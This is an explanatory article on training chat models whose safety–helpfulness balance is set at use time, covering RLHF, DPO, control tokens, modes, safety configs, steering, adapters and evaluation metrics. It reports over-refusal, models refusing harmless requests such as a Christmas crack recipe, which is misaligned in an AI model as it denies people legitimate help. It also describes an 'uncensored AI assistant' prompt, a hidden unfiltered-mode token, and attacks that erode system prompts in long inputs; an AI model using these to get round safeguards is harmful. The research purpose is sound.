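# Fine-tuning language models with adjustable safety and helpfulness settings, without new human labels

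## Why the balance between safety and helpfulness is usually fixed

Developers train chat models, which are language models that answer people's requests in conversation, to be both helpful and safe. A helpful answer provides the information or work someone asked for, and a safe answer doesn't lead to harm. Often an answer can be both, but when it can't, one aim must take priority. Most developers decide which one during training, so every user gets the same balance. Fine-tuning with adjustable settings is a family of training methods that leave part of this decision open until someone uses the model.

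### How a chat model is made

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. A neural network processes a huge body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. Meta used 2 trillion tokens for its Llama 2 models, as Touvron, Martin and colleagues report in *Llama 2* (2023). Llama 2 is old by now, but its developers described their process in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

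A pretrained model continues text, and it may follow a question with more questions as readily as with an answer. Developers change that by fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller amount of chosen data. In supervised fine-tuning, people write prompts and good answers to them, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. Meta collected 27,540 such examples. In one, the prompt is a request for a brutal roast with swearing, and the annotator's answer is a polite refusal. Choices like this begin to set the balance between safety and helpfulness.

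People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one. In the next stage an annotator therefore sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a language model altered so that it outputs a single score for an answer. Its training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

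where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, here the estimated probability that a person prefers $y_c$. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one.

The chat model then practises against the reward model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The standard algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the model moves in any one update. The goal is

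$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. Without this penalty, the model can learn to give odd answers that the reward model scores too highly and people dislike.

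A developer can also skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the goal above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best model takes the old probabilities and multiplies up the answers with high reward. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. A comparison between two answers depends only on the difference of their rewards, and since both answers have the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the difference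 into the reward model's loss leaves a loss for the chat model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the other, and $h(y)$ measures how much more likely training has made the answer $y$. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other, and the update is largest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the reference model in the formula serves the same purpose as the KL penalty.

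After training, an operator can still write a system prompt, which is text that comes before the conversation and applies to every turn, but the model also has to be trained to follow it. Early versions of Llama 2's chat model stopped following such instructions after a few turns, and Meta needed an extra round of fine-tuning to make them last for 20 turns or more. Meta also generated safer answers by placing a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before hostile prompts. It then trained the model on those answers with the line removed, which built the instruction's effect into the weights, where an operator can't remove it by editing the system prompt.

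### Two scores for one answer

An answer can be scored separately for safety and helpfulness. In *Towards Safety and Helpfulness Balanced Responses via Controllable Large Language Models*, Tuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) define helpfulness as how well an answer fulfils the request and provides the needed information. They rate safety by how likely the answer is to harm users or their surroundings, with a high score for a low risk. Touvron and colleagues give two examples of answers whose scores differ widely. An explanation of how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. A refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness.

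Much of the work on these two scores builds on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, which Bai, Jones and colleagues describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For the helpful half, paid workers asked a model for assistance and picked the more helpful of two answers. For the harmless half, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and the workers agreed with the researchers on only about 63% of a sample of about 320 comparisons.

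Picking the worst answer produced many examples of what to avoid but little information about what makes a good reply to a dangerous request, so a bare "I can't answer that" was enough to score highly. At one stage, many of Anthropic's models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues also found that a reward model trained mainly on one quality did worse than chance on the other. Meta responded to this tension by training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which helped more with helpfulness than with safety. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety reward model 56.2%. On the safety comparisons, the safety reward model agreed with them 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness reward model 62.8%. These figures don't prove that a single reward model would fail,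 since Bai and colleagues found that larger ones trained on a mixture handled both qualities well.

PPO needs a single reward, though, so Meta had to combine the two scores again. If a prompt was tagged as risky, or if the answer's safety score fell below 0.15, the safety score became the reward. Otherwise, the helpfulness score did. This rule largely sets the balance between safety and helpfulness. Meta's researchers chose the 0.15 threshold by checking how well it separated unsafe answers from safe ones on their own test set. The rule shaped the chat model's weights during training, so someone who later downloads the model can't change the balance by adjusting the threshold.

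### Refusals of harmless requests

Safety training is known to cause over-refusal, in which a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. Touvron and colleagues tested for this by training six versions of Llama 2 with the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 examples, and different amounts of safety data, from none to all of roughly 100,000 examples. As the safety data grew, average safety scores rose a great deal and average helpfulness scores stayed level. But on 210 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 15% to 27%. For example, a request for a recipe for Christmas crack, which is a sweet, drew a warning about crack cocaine. On ordinary prompts, such refusals stayed near 0.05% even with all the safety data, so they had little effect on the average helpfulness scores.

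In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) got a similar result with far less data. They fine-tuned the older LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. About 500 to 1,000 safety examples were enough to make its answers much less harmful. With 2,000, the model was over-cautious on more than half of 50 harmless test questions, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

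Recent work traces the refusal of harmless requests to surface features of the training data. Harmful requests also contain harmless phrases, and according to Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, the model learns to treat those phrases as cues for refusal too. "How to kill a python process", an example from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), contains the word "kill" but is a question about stopping a computer program. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the sentence in the training answers that declines the request, as distinct from the reasons that follow it. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained with correct safety labels may still reject harmless questions.

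A good deal of over-refusal is therefore plain error, and better training could remove it without giving anyone a setting to adjust. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, supply the best evidence for this view. They tested 21 models whose weights are public and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it produced harmful content when a prompt invited it. These are the rates for four of the models on OR-Bench, a set of prompts for testing over-refusal:

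| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Gave harmful answers to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did well on both safety and refusals, and Airavata did badly on both, so a developer does not always have to accept more refusals to make a model safer. Rates also stayed similar from one generation to the next within a family of models. Al Hasan and Biswas take this as a sign that fine-tuning matters more than size or architecture, but they had too few generations for the difference between families to be statistically significant.

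### One question, two people

Even with better training, the right answer to some requests would still depend on who is asking. Tuan and colleagues use the example "tell me how to make a potion". A scientist should get the steps in detail, while a child should get a safe answer that protects them and their surroundings.

OpenAI had the same difficulty with InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the example of toxic text, which is harmful in a chatbot but useful to someone building a filter to detect it. The researchers asked labellers to mark potentially harmful outputs, but stopped because the labellers had to guess too much about how people would use the outputs. The researchers concluded that nobody can train a system to fit everyone's preferences at once, and suggested models that take a particular group's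 preferences as an input.

The mathematics of training also fixes the balance. An ordinary chat model's probabilities $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ depend only on the text $x$, so if the scientist and the child type the same words, the model draws its answers to both from the same distribution. Training on both people's preferences does not change this. Suppose that half the comparisons for the potion request favour the detailed answer and half the cautious one. The average DPO loss on those comparisons is then lowest when the difference inside $\sigma$ is zero, so the relative odds of the two answers stay where they were in the reference model. If 80% of the comparisons favour caution, the model becomes more cautious with both the scientist and the child.

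Tuan and colleagues tried adjusting a finished Llama 2 chat model by stating the requested levels of safety and helpfulness in its prompt, but the scores of its answers hardly changed. That model, at least, needed further training to follow such instructions.

A developer could also train one model for scientists and another for children, but collecting the human judgements would be harder than getting the computing power. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining. For the largest InstructGPT model, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work) for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for the model trained with PPO, against 3,640 for pretraining. Meta gathered more than 1.4 million human comparisons of model answers for Llama 2, and had to keep gathering them every week because a reward model becomes less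 accurate as the chat model's answers change. A developer who wanted separate guidelines for each use would have to repeat at least some of that work, then test and host every model separately. Combining five levels of safety with five of helpfulness would require 25 models.

Methods for adjustable safety and helpfulness instead train one model to take the desired balance as part of its input. The balance can be given as a token, a number, a named mode or a safety config (a plain-language description of permitted and forbidden content). The training data come from the model itself, existing reward models or other language models, so the developer does not need to pay people for new labels.

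## What counts as an adjustable control

A control is any input that someone sets when using a model in order to change how safe or how helpful its answer is. A control $c$ gives the model a second input besides the prompt $x$, so its probabilities become

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x, c)$$

The weights $\theta$ are the same for every value of $c$. A scientist using a laboratory tool and a child using a children's app can type the same words and get different answers, because the operators of the two products have set $c$ differently.

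The answers must also change in the direction that the setting states. Chat models choose tokens partly at random, so two answers to one prompt usually differ anyway. Suppose $c$ is a requested amount of safety and $s(x,y)$ is a safety score. The control works if a higher setting $c'$ gives a higher average score than $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(x,y)\mid c'\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[s(x,y)\mid c\big] \quad \text{for } c' > c$$

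The average covers many prompts because the setting has little effect on the answers to some of them. For example, "List some BBQ menus", a prompt from Tuan and colleagues, rarely gets an unsafe answer at any setting.

*CLEAR* (2026) adjusts safety while the model runs, but it has no adjustable control in this sense. It uses an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while the original weights stay frozen. The adapter pushes the model towards refusal, and a small network called a gate sets the adapter's strength between 0 and 1 for each prompt. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rate of attacks from the HarmBench test set fell from 32.3% to 0.5%. The model also scored about 7 percentage points higher on school mathematics than with a safety adapter that was always on. But the gate computes the strength from $x$ alone, so the whole system is still $\pi(y\mid x)$, and the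 adapter's strength is the same for the scientist and the child if they type the same words.

### Five forms

A target level specifies a particular score. Tuan and colleagues put a control token such as `[helpful=1][harmless=0.2]` in the input to request a very helpful answer with a low safety score. They considered plain descriptions such as "helpful and unsafe" but chose numbers, which are easier to measure and to compare across methods.

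A preference weight is how much one goal counts relative to another. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) begin the input with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each goal. The percentages always add up to 100.

A mode is one of a few named behaviours. Gallego (2024), in *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, switches between two opposite system prompts. One is "You are an uncensored AI assistant", and the other describes a helpful yet harmless assistant that avoids illegal or harmful content. A mode's name can also be a random string, as in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The string `rfcd91bo` selects safe, constructive answers, a second string selects unfiltered answers, and a third selects refusals. The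 server adds the string where users can't see it, so that they can't guess how to turn on the unfiltered mode.

A safety config describes in ordinary language what content is allowed. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for a game development firm. One rule begins "We allow violent content that includes slurs, cursing, threats" and also permits blood and dead bodies, but not severed limbs.

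An operator can also write a policy that assigns an action to each risk category. *Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called PACT, which has three actions: comply with the request, guide the user towards something constructive, or reject the request briefly. For example, an operator can define a gambling category as "content involving odds, gambling mechanics, gaming culture, or industry background" and assign it "comply". The policy also specifies which action applies when a request falls into several categories. A fixed list of critical risks, such as chemical weapons, overrides anything the operator writes.

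These forms differ in how finely they divide up topics. A number or a mode applies to every topic at once, and PACT was designed in response to this limitation. A medical chatbot, for example, should discuss drugs but block instructions for making weapons, and a single mode can't set these separately. Safety configs and category policies can, but they have no simple scale that someone could adjust in small steps.

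### Target levels and weights on a harmless prompt

"Harmless=0.2" sets a target safety score, while "20% harmless" sets how much safety counts in a weighted score. This example uses invented scores for three possible answers to the earlier barbecue prompt. The target is 0.2 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, and the distance from it is the sum of the two squared differences. The weighted score counts safety at 20% and helpfulness at 80%.

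| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Distance from target | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good menu | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.57 | **0.91** |
| A menu that recommends half-raw chicken | 0.20 | 0.60 | **0.16** | 0.52 |
| A refusal | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.54 | 0.24 |

The half-raw chicken comes closest to the target, because the good menu is far safer than the target. The good menu scores higher under the weights because it is both safe and helpful, and a low weight on safety gives no reason to make an answer dangerous.

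People who set safety low are usually willing to accept some risk but don't want harm. A target safety level expresses this poorly unless the model treats it as a minimum. In one of Tuan and colleagues' training methods, the reward falls as the safety score moves away from the target in either direction, so an answer can lose reward for being too safe. A low target does suit some uses, such as red-teaming, in which a developer deliberately produces harmful text to test its defences. Si and colleagues built their unfiltered mode for that purpose.

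Weights work badly at the extremes. With 100% of the weight on harmlessness, the refusal in the table outscores the good menu by 1.00 to 0.95, because helpfulness no longer counts. Lee and colleagues show the same effect with the question "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" With all the weight on helpfulness, their model listed deer, ducks, elk and other animals. At 50% each, it gave a similar list and added advice to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

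The operator also can't tell from a weight how safe an answer will be. The same 80% weight may produce a safety score of 0.6 on one prompt and 0.99 on another, and its effect depends on the scales of the reward models. If the helpfulness scores were twice as spread out, helpfulness would outweigh safety more often at the same setting. With a target level, the operator knows what score to expect if the control works. But the developer must know the range of each reward in advance, which Lee and colleagues consider a drawback of earlier methods that write reward values into the prompt.

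### Filters and merged models

An output filter is a separate model that reads a prompt or an answer and blocks it if it breaks a rule. Filters can be adjustable too. With *SingGuard* (2026), an operator can replace the default risk categories with other rules at the time of use. Changing these rules doesn't change what the chat model writes, so a filter can make a service stricter than its chat model but not more permissive. If the chat model refuses to write a fight scene for a game studio, loosening the filter won't help.

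Filters are practical because a developer can update one without retraining the chat model. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) weigh this advantage against the added computation, since a separate filter as large as the chat model doubles the total. A developer can also combine a filter with a control. Si and colleagues suggest that the server could insert the string for the refusal mode when a filter flags a prompt as risky.

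Merging takes place in the weights. In the method called rewarded soups, a developer trains one model for each goal and then averages their weights in the desired proportion. For safety and helpfulness, the merged model is

$$\theta(w) = w\,\theta_{\text{safe}} + (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{help}}$$

Here each setting $w$ produces a different set of weights, so the probabilities are $\pi_{\theta(w)}(y\mid x)$ and this doesn't meet the definition's requirement of one set of weights. A server with many users needs a separate merged model for every balance in use, whereas one model with a control in the text can serve them all. The models being merged must also share an architecture and a starting point.

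Lee and colleagues object that no model has been trained at the intermediate settings. Rewarded soups relies on the assumption that averaging two models' weights gives a sensible average of their behaviour. Another method mixes the models' next-token probabilities, but the server has to run every model for every token.

### Activation steering

For each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, one at each layer. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs:

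$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is a hidden state, $v$ a fixed direction and $\alpha$ the strength. To find a direction for refusal, researchers can take the average hidden state on harmful prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average on harmless prompts that it answers. The weights stay the same and the operator sets $\alpha$ at the time of use, so steering fits the definition if $\alpha$ counts as an input. The difference from a fine-tuned control is that the model has had no training on what any value of $\alpha$ should mean.

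That makes the strength hard to choose. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested three small models with 150 concepts and 50 prompts. The useful range of strengths varied substantially between concepts, and it also depended on the prompt, the steering method and the model. *DIAL* (2026) traces part of the problem to the examples researchers use to find the directions, because each example either follows an instruction or doesn't. As a result, increasing the strength doesn't reliably increase adherence, and it can make the text less fluent.

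Refusal may be easier to adjust than most behaviors. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) had to search for a good strength and found one at 0.3. Changing the strength then gave a smooth trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests.

### Adapters with adjustable strength

A common kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds an update $\Delta W$ to some of the model's weight matrices. $\Delta W$ is the product of two thin matrices, so it contains few numbers to train. An operator who keeps it separate can scale it:

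$$W + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the original model, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the trained one. *LARA* (2026) describes a different adapter with the same property. As its strength rose from 0 to 1, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, moved steadily from the original model's value to the trained one's. Beyond 1 the adapter overshot, and more so with adapters at several layers. Perplexity doesn't measure safety, though, so other work has to show whether safety changes as smoothly.

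Lowet and Kurzeja tested that directly. They used Claude Opus 5 to generate about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. A matching set came from a handbook on careful work, which had no ethical content. They trained an adapter on each set and subtracted the handbook adapter from the constitution adapter to remove the effects of shared style and format. At full strength on Qwen3.5-4B, the resulting adapter increased resistance to multi-turn attacks by about 30 percentage points. It also increased refusals of harmless prompts by 10 to 18 points, about as much as activation steering towards refusal did. Lowering the strength gradually reduced both the protection and these refusals.

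Krishna and colleagues blend outputs instead of weights. Their model computes two sets of logits, the raw scores behind the next-token probabilities, and mixes them:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[\lambda\, z_{\text{base}} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{adapter}}\big]$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and a lower $\lambda$ gives the safety adapter more influence. The researchers started from Zephyr-7B, which had no explicit safety training, and trained the adapters on Anthropic's existing comparisons. An adapter built from copies of the last two layers added about 6% to the computation. With $\lambda$ at 0, it cut the score on StrongREJECT, a test of how much a model helps with harmful requests, by 86% and kept 92% of the conversation quality score. At its best setting, a much smaller adapter cut the StrongREJECT score by only 45% with similar quality, and lowering $\lambda$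 further quickly spoiled the answers. The usable range of $\lambda$ therefore depends on the adapter and can be narrower than the formula allows.

They also added a classifier that turns the adapter on only for unsafe prompts. With the larger adapter, conversation quality then stayed at the original 7.07 out of 10, while the StrongREJECT score fell from 0.58 to 0.11. The classifier controls when the system intervenes, as the gate does in *CLEAR*, but here the operator can still set the strength of the intervention.

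*DIAL* comes closest to a fine-tuned control, because its adapter learns from many levels of strength. For any instruction, such as "Be humorous", the training signal combines the model's probabilities with and without the instruction:

$$\pi_\alpha \propto \pi_{\text{without}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{with}}^{\,\alpha}$$

A level of 1 gives the instruction its normal effect, lower levels weaken it, and higher levels exaggerate it. The adapter takes the instruction and the level as inputs and learns to match the probabilities for levels from 0.5 to 2. It needs no labelled answers or judge model. In tests, concepts such as "Shakespeare" appeared more strongly as the level rose. The paper proposes the same control for child-safety instructions, but its reported tests cover concepts, personas and instructions that a program can check, such as answering in the JSON data format.

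Anyone who can write a system prompt can use a text control, but only whoever runs the model can scale an adapter. A single adapter strength also can't express a rule such as "allow violence but not gore". However, a system prompt can lose its effect in a long input. Lowet and Kurzeja inserted passages from Project Gutenberg books between a safety system prompt and an attack. As the passages grew longer, the prompt protected the model less, until the model did worse than with no system prompt. The adapters, which act at every token, kept protecting it. The experiment used ordinary system prompts, so it doesn't settle whether a text control learned through fine-tuning would fade in the same way, but the risk is plausible because such a control occupies the same place in the input.

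### Is a plain instruction already a control?

"Be more careful" is a control, by the definition above, if testing shows that it makes a model's answers safer on average. Tuan and colleagues tested prompting on Llama-2-chat-7B with four wordings. Two were numerical tokens, and two were sentences stating whether the answer should be helpful and safe. Prompting had almost no effect. Across the 8,390 prompts of Anthropic's test set, the correlation between the requested safety and the safety score was 0.004, and a higher safety setting raised the safety score in 48% of comparisons, when chance alone would give 50%. For helpfulness, the correlation was also 0.004, and a higher setting raised the score in 49% of comparisons.

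This 2024 result comes from a model with 7 billion parameters and is weak evidence of what current models can do. The model's safety training may also have contributed. Tuan and colleagues note that the model gives almost only safe answers to many prompts, which leaves little an instruction can change. However, Lee and colleagues saw something similar in the Llama-2-7B base model, which has no such training. Stating weights in the prompt barely changed its answers, and after fine-tuning the range was four to five times as wide.

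Gallego's results, from the same year and with a model of the same size, were much better. Before any extra training, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B gave a safe answer in 73% of cases with a system prompt requiring safe answers, and an uncensored answer in 85% with one requiring uncensored answers. The task was easier, though, because the model only had to choose between two opposite behaviours, which were easy to tell apart because all the requests were harmful. Tuan and colleagues' model had to match different levels of safety and helpfulness, on prompts that were often harmless.

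Newer models follow such instructions better. On Qwen3.5-4B, Lowet and Kurzeja found that a safety system prompt blocked short, single-turn attacks about as well as their adapters did. Si and colleagues gave written policies to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, without fine-tuning it for the task. On requests that the policies allowed, it scored 0.974 out of 1 for giving helpful answers within the rules, slightly higher than their own fine-tuned PACT, which scored 0.959. In a harder test, they randomly assigned actions to categories that PACT had not seen in training. On requests that the policy said to fulfil, gpt-oss-120b scored only 0.486, while PACT scored 0.885. Earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with a safety config in its prompt than without one.

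A current model may follow a reasonable policy without special training but revert to its default behavior when the policy is unusual. Small differences of degree are even harder for it to follow. *DIAL* opens with the example of a user who writes "Keep it short", gets an answer that is far too short and has to rephrase the request.

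## How to measure whether a control works

To test a control, researchers give a model the same prompts at several settings, score each answer and compare the scores with the settings. The scores come from reward models or from judge models, which are language models prompted to grade or classify answers. When the control is a target level, researchers can measure how far each answer's score is from the one requested. Modes and safety configs include no target score, so researchers have to check whether the model behaved as requested.

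### Four measures for target levels

Tuan and colleagues apply each of four measures separately to safety and to helpfulness. For $M$ prompts with $N$ settings each, let $s_{jk}$ be the level requested for prompt $j$ at setting $k$, and let $r_{jk}$ be the reward model's score for the answer.

The micro correlation is the Pearson correlation between requested levels and scores, pooled across all the answers. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie on a falling straight line.

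$$\text{micro} = \mathrm{corr}\big(\{(s_{jk},\, r_{jk})\}_{\text{all } j,k}\big)$$

The macro correlation computes the same quantity within each prompt and then averages over prompts:

$$\text{macro} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathrm{corr}\big(\{(s_{jk},\, r_{jk})\}_{k=1}^{N}\big)$$

The mean absolute error is the average distance between the requested level and the score:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{N} |s_{jk} - r_{jk}|$$

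For the binary test, the tester changes only one of the two settings and counts how often the higher level gets the higher score.

$$\text{binary test} = \Pr\big[r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)\big] \quad \text{where } s^+ > s^-$$

Here is an invented example with two prompts and two safety settings:

| Prompt | Safety score at setting 0.2 | Safety score at setting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Harmless | 0.90 | 0.95 |

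The micro correlation is about 0.61. The four errors are 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.05, with an average of about 0.24. The macro correlation and the binary test are both 1, the maximum, even though the score for the harmless prompt rose by only 0.05.

The binary test ignores the size of a change, so a rise of 0.001 would count as much as the rise of 0.60 on the risky prompt. The macro correlation also ignores size. With two settings per prompt, each prompt's correlation is either 1 or −1 unless the scores tie, so it contains the same information as the binary test. With more settings, it also reflects how closely the scores follow a straight line, but not how steep that line is.

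The micro correlation is lower because the two prompts start from different levels. The harmless prompt gets a safe answer even at the low setting, which weakens the overall relationship between settings and scores. Tuan and colleagues added the macro correlation to remove such differences between prompts. But both correlations can be perfect even when the control does almost nothing. For example, both would be 1 if every prompt scored 0.50 at the low setting and 0.51 at the high one.

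That model would have a high mean error, about 0.40, the same as a model that ignored the setting and always scored 0.50. However, most of the error in the example comes from the safe answer to the harmless prompt at setting 0.2. The good barbecue menu had the same problem with a low target. A high error can therefore mean that the control is weak or that the target made no sense for the prompt.

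### Changes that nobody requested

Each of the four measures covers only one score at a time. If a higher safety setting makes answers safer but much less helpful, the safety results will still look good. Tuan and colleagues check for this separately by testing whether the helpfulness setting affects helpfulness more than the safety setting does.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, propose a way to measure both kinds of change together. They treat a text as a point with one coordinate for each quality. Let $z_0$ be the starting text, $z^*$ the requested result and $\hat z$ the actual result. They split the error $z^* - \hat z$ into a part $e_\parallel$ along the requested direction and a part $e_\perp$ at right angles to it:

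$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\|e_\parallel\|}{\|z^* - z_0\|}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\|e_\perp\|}{\|\hat z - z_0\|}$$

Miscalibration is how far the model overshot or undershot the requested change, divided by the size of that change. The side-effect ratio is the size of the unrequested change divided by the size of the total change. Suppose an answer scores 0.5 for safety and 0.8 for helpfulness, and someone requests 0.9 for safety with the same helpfulness. The new answer scores 0.7 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, which the binary test would count as a success. But half of the requested safety gain is missing, so miscalibration is 0.5. Helpfulness also fell by 0.2, so the side-effect ratio is 0.2/√(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.71.

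Chang and colleagues tried these measures by asking models from 2025 or earlier to rewrite texts with a different reading difficulty, formality, variety of words or length. Even Llama-3.3-70B, which had the fewest side effects, had a median ratio of 0.718. The researchers chose qualities that a fixed formula can measure, so that scoring errors couldn't be mistaken for model errors. Safety and helpfulness have no such formula, and the choice of scorer can change the result a great deal.

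### Reranking and held-out scorers

Many methods for adjustable safety use reward models to choose or score their training data. If the same reward models are also used to evaluate the finished model, it will get high scores for exploiting their mistakes. A held-out scorer, meaning a reward model or judge model that had no part in training, reduces this risk because the finished model wasn't optimized for its scores.

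Tuan and colleagues' results for reranking show how large the difference can be. Reranking needs no fine-tuning. For each request, they sampled three answers from Llama 2's chat model, scored them with the safety and helpfulness reward models, and kept the answer whose scores were nearest the target. They then graded the kept answers twice, with the reward models that had chosen them and with held-out ones:

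| Scorer | Macro correlation for safety | Binary test for safety | Mean error for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that chose the answers | 0.670 | 0.859 | 0.483 |
| Held-out reward models | 0.262 | 0.634 | 0.487 |

Selection can produce a good test result even when the answers don't differ in safety. Suppose all the answers to a prompt are equally safe, and their scores differ only by chance. For a high target, reranking keeps the highest-scoring of three answers. For a low target, it keeps the lowest-scoring of three others. The high-target answer then scores higher 95% of the time, because the binary test fails only if all three scores in the high-target group are below all three in the low-target group. If an independent scorer rated the two selected answers, the high-target answer would score higher 50% of the time.

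Real answers do differ in safety, and reranking still beat chance when held-out scorers rated the answers. But it changed the scores very little. Even when the reward models that chose the answers also scored them, reranking's mean error was 0.483, compared with 0.500 for prompting alone. Tuan and colleagues also plotted the changes in score and concluded that much of reranking's apparent success came from differences too small to be meaningful.

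Some of the drop may occur because the held-out reward models are noisier, which would weaken the correlation for every method. The macro correlation for the better of two models fine-tuned on self-generated answers also fell, from 0.428 to 0.231. That is a loss of 46%, compared with 61% for reranking, so reranking probably benefited more from its link with the original scorers. Reranking's lead over the fine-tuned model shrank from 0.24 to 0.03.

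Tuan and colleagues argue that their training methods did not overfit the reward models, because the two sets of results follow a similar pattern. This is reasonable for the two models in both tables, but the held-out table omits their reinforcement learning variant. An independent test would have been most useful for this variant, because it trained directly on the original scorers' output and had the best safety results with those scorers, including a macro correlation of 0.708.

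A held-out reward model can also be wrong, or can measure helpfulness differently. Tuan and colleagues describe an answer that declined a harmful request and urged the user to contact mental health professionals. The reward models used in training scored it as extremely helpful, but the held-out ones scored it as unhelpful. Only a comparison with human judgements could show which scores were closer to what users want.

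### CoSA-Score for written policies

With a safety config, the same answer can be safe for one operator and unsafe for another. Zhang and colleagues therefore grade an answer against the config that was in force. A judge model or a person gives it a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1, and a safety label $f$ that is 1 if the answer obeys the config and −1 if it breaks it. The CoSA-Score is the average product over $n$ answers:

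$$\text{CoSA-Score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i f_i$$

Suppose a game studio's config allows a bloody fight scene but not severed limbs. Three models with different habits might score as follows:

| Request | Follows the config | Does everything asked | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight scene (allowed) | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Severed limbs (forbidden) | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
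| CoSA-Score | **0.45** | **0** | **0** |

A model that refuses everything scores zero because none of its answers is helpful. This is an advantage over a plain safety rate, which would give it 100%. But the model that does everything asked also scores zero here, because its forbidden answer cancels its permitted one. Zhang and colleagues also report the rates of helpful safe answers and helpful unsafe answers, which distinguish the two models.

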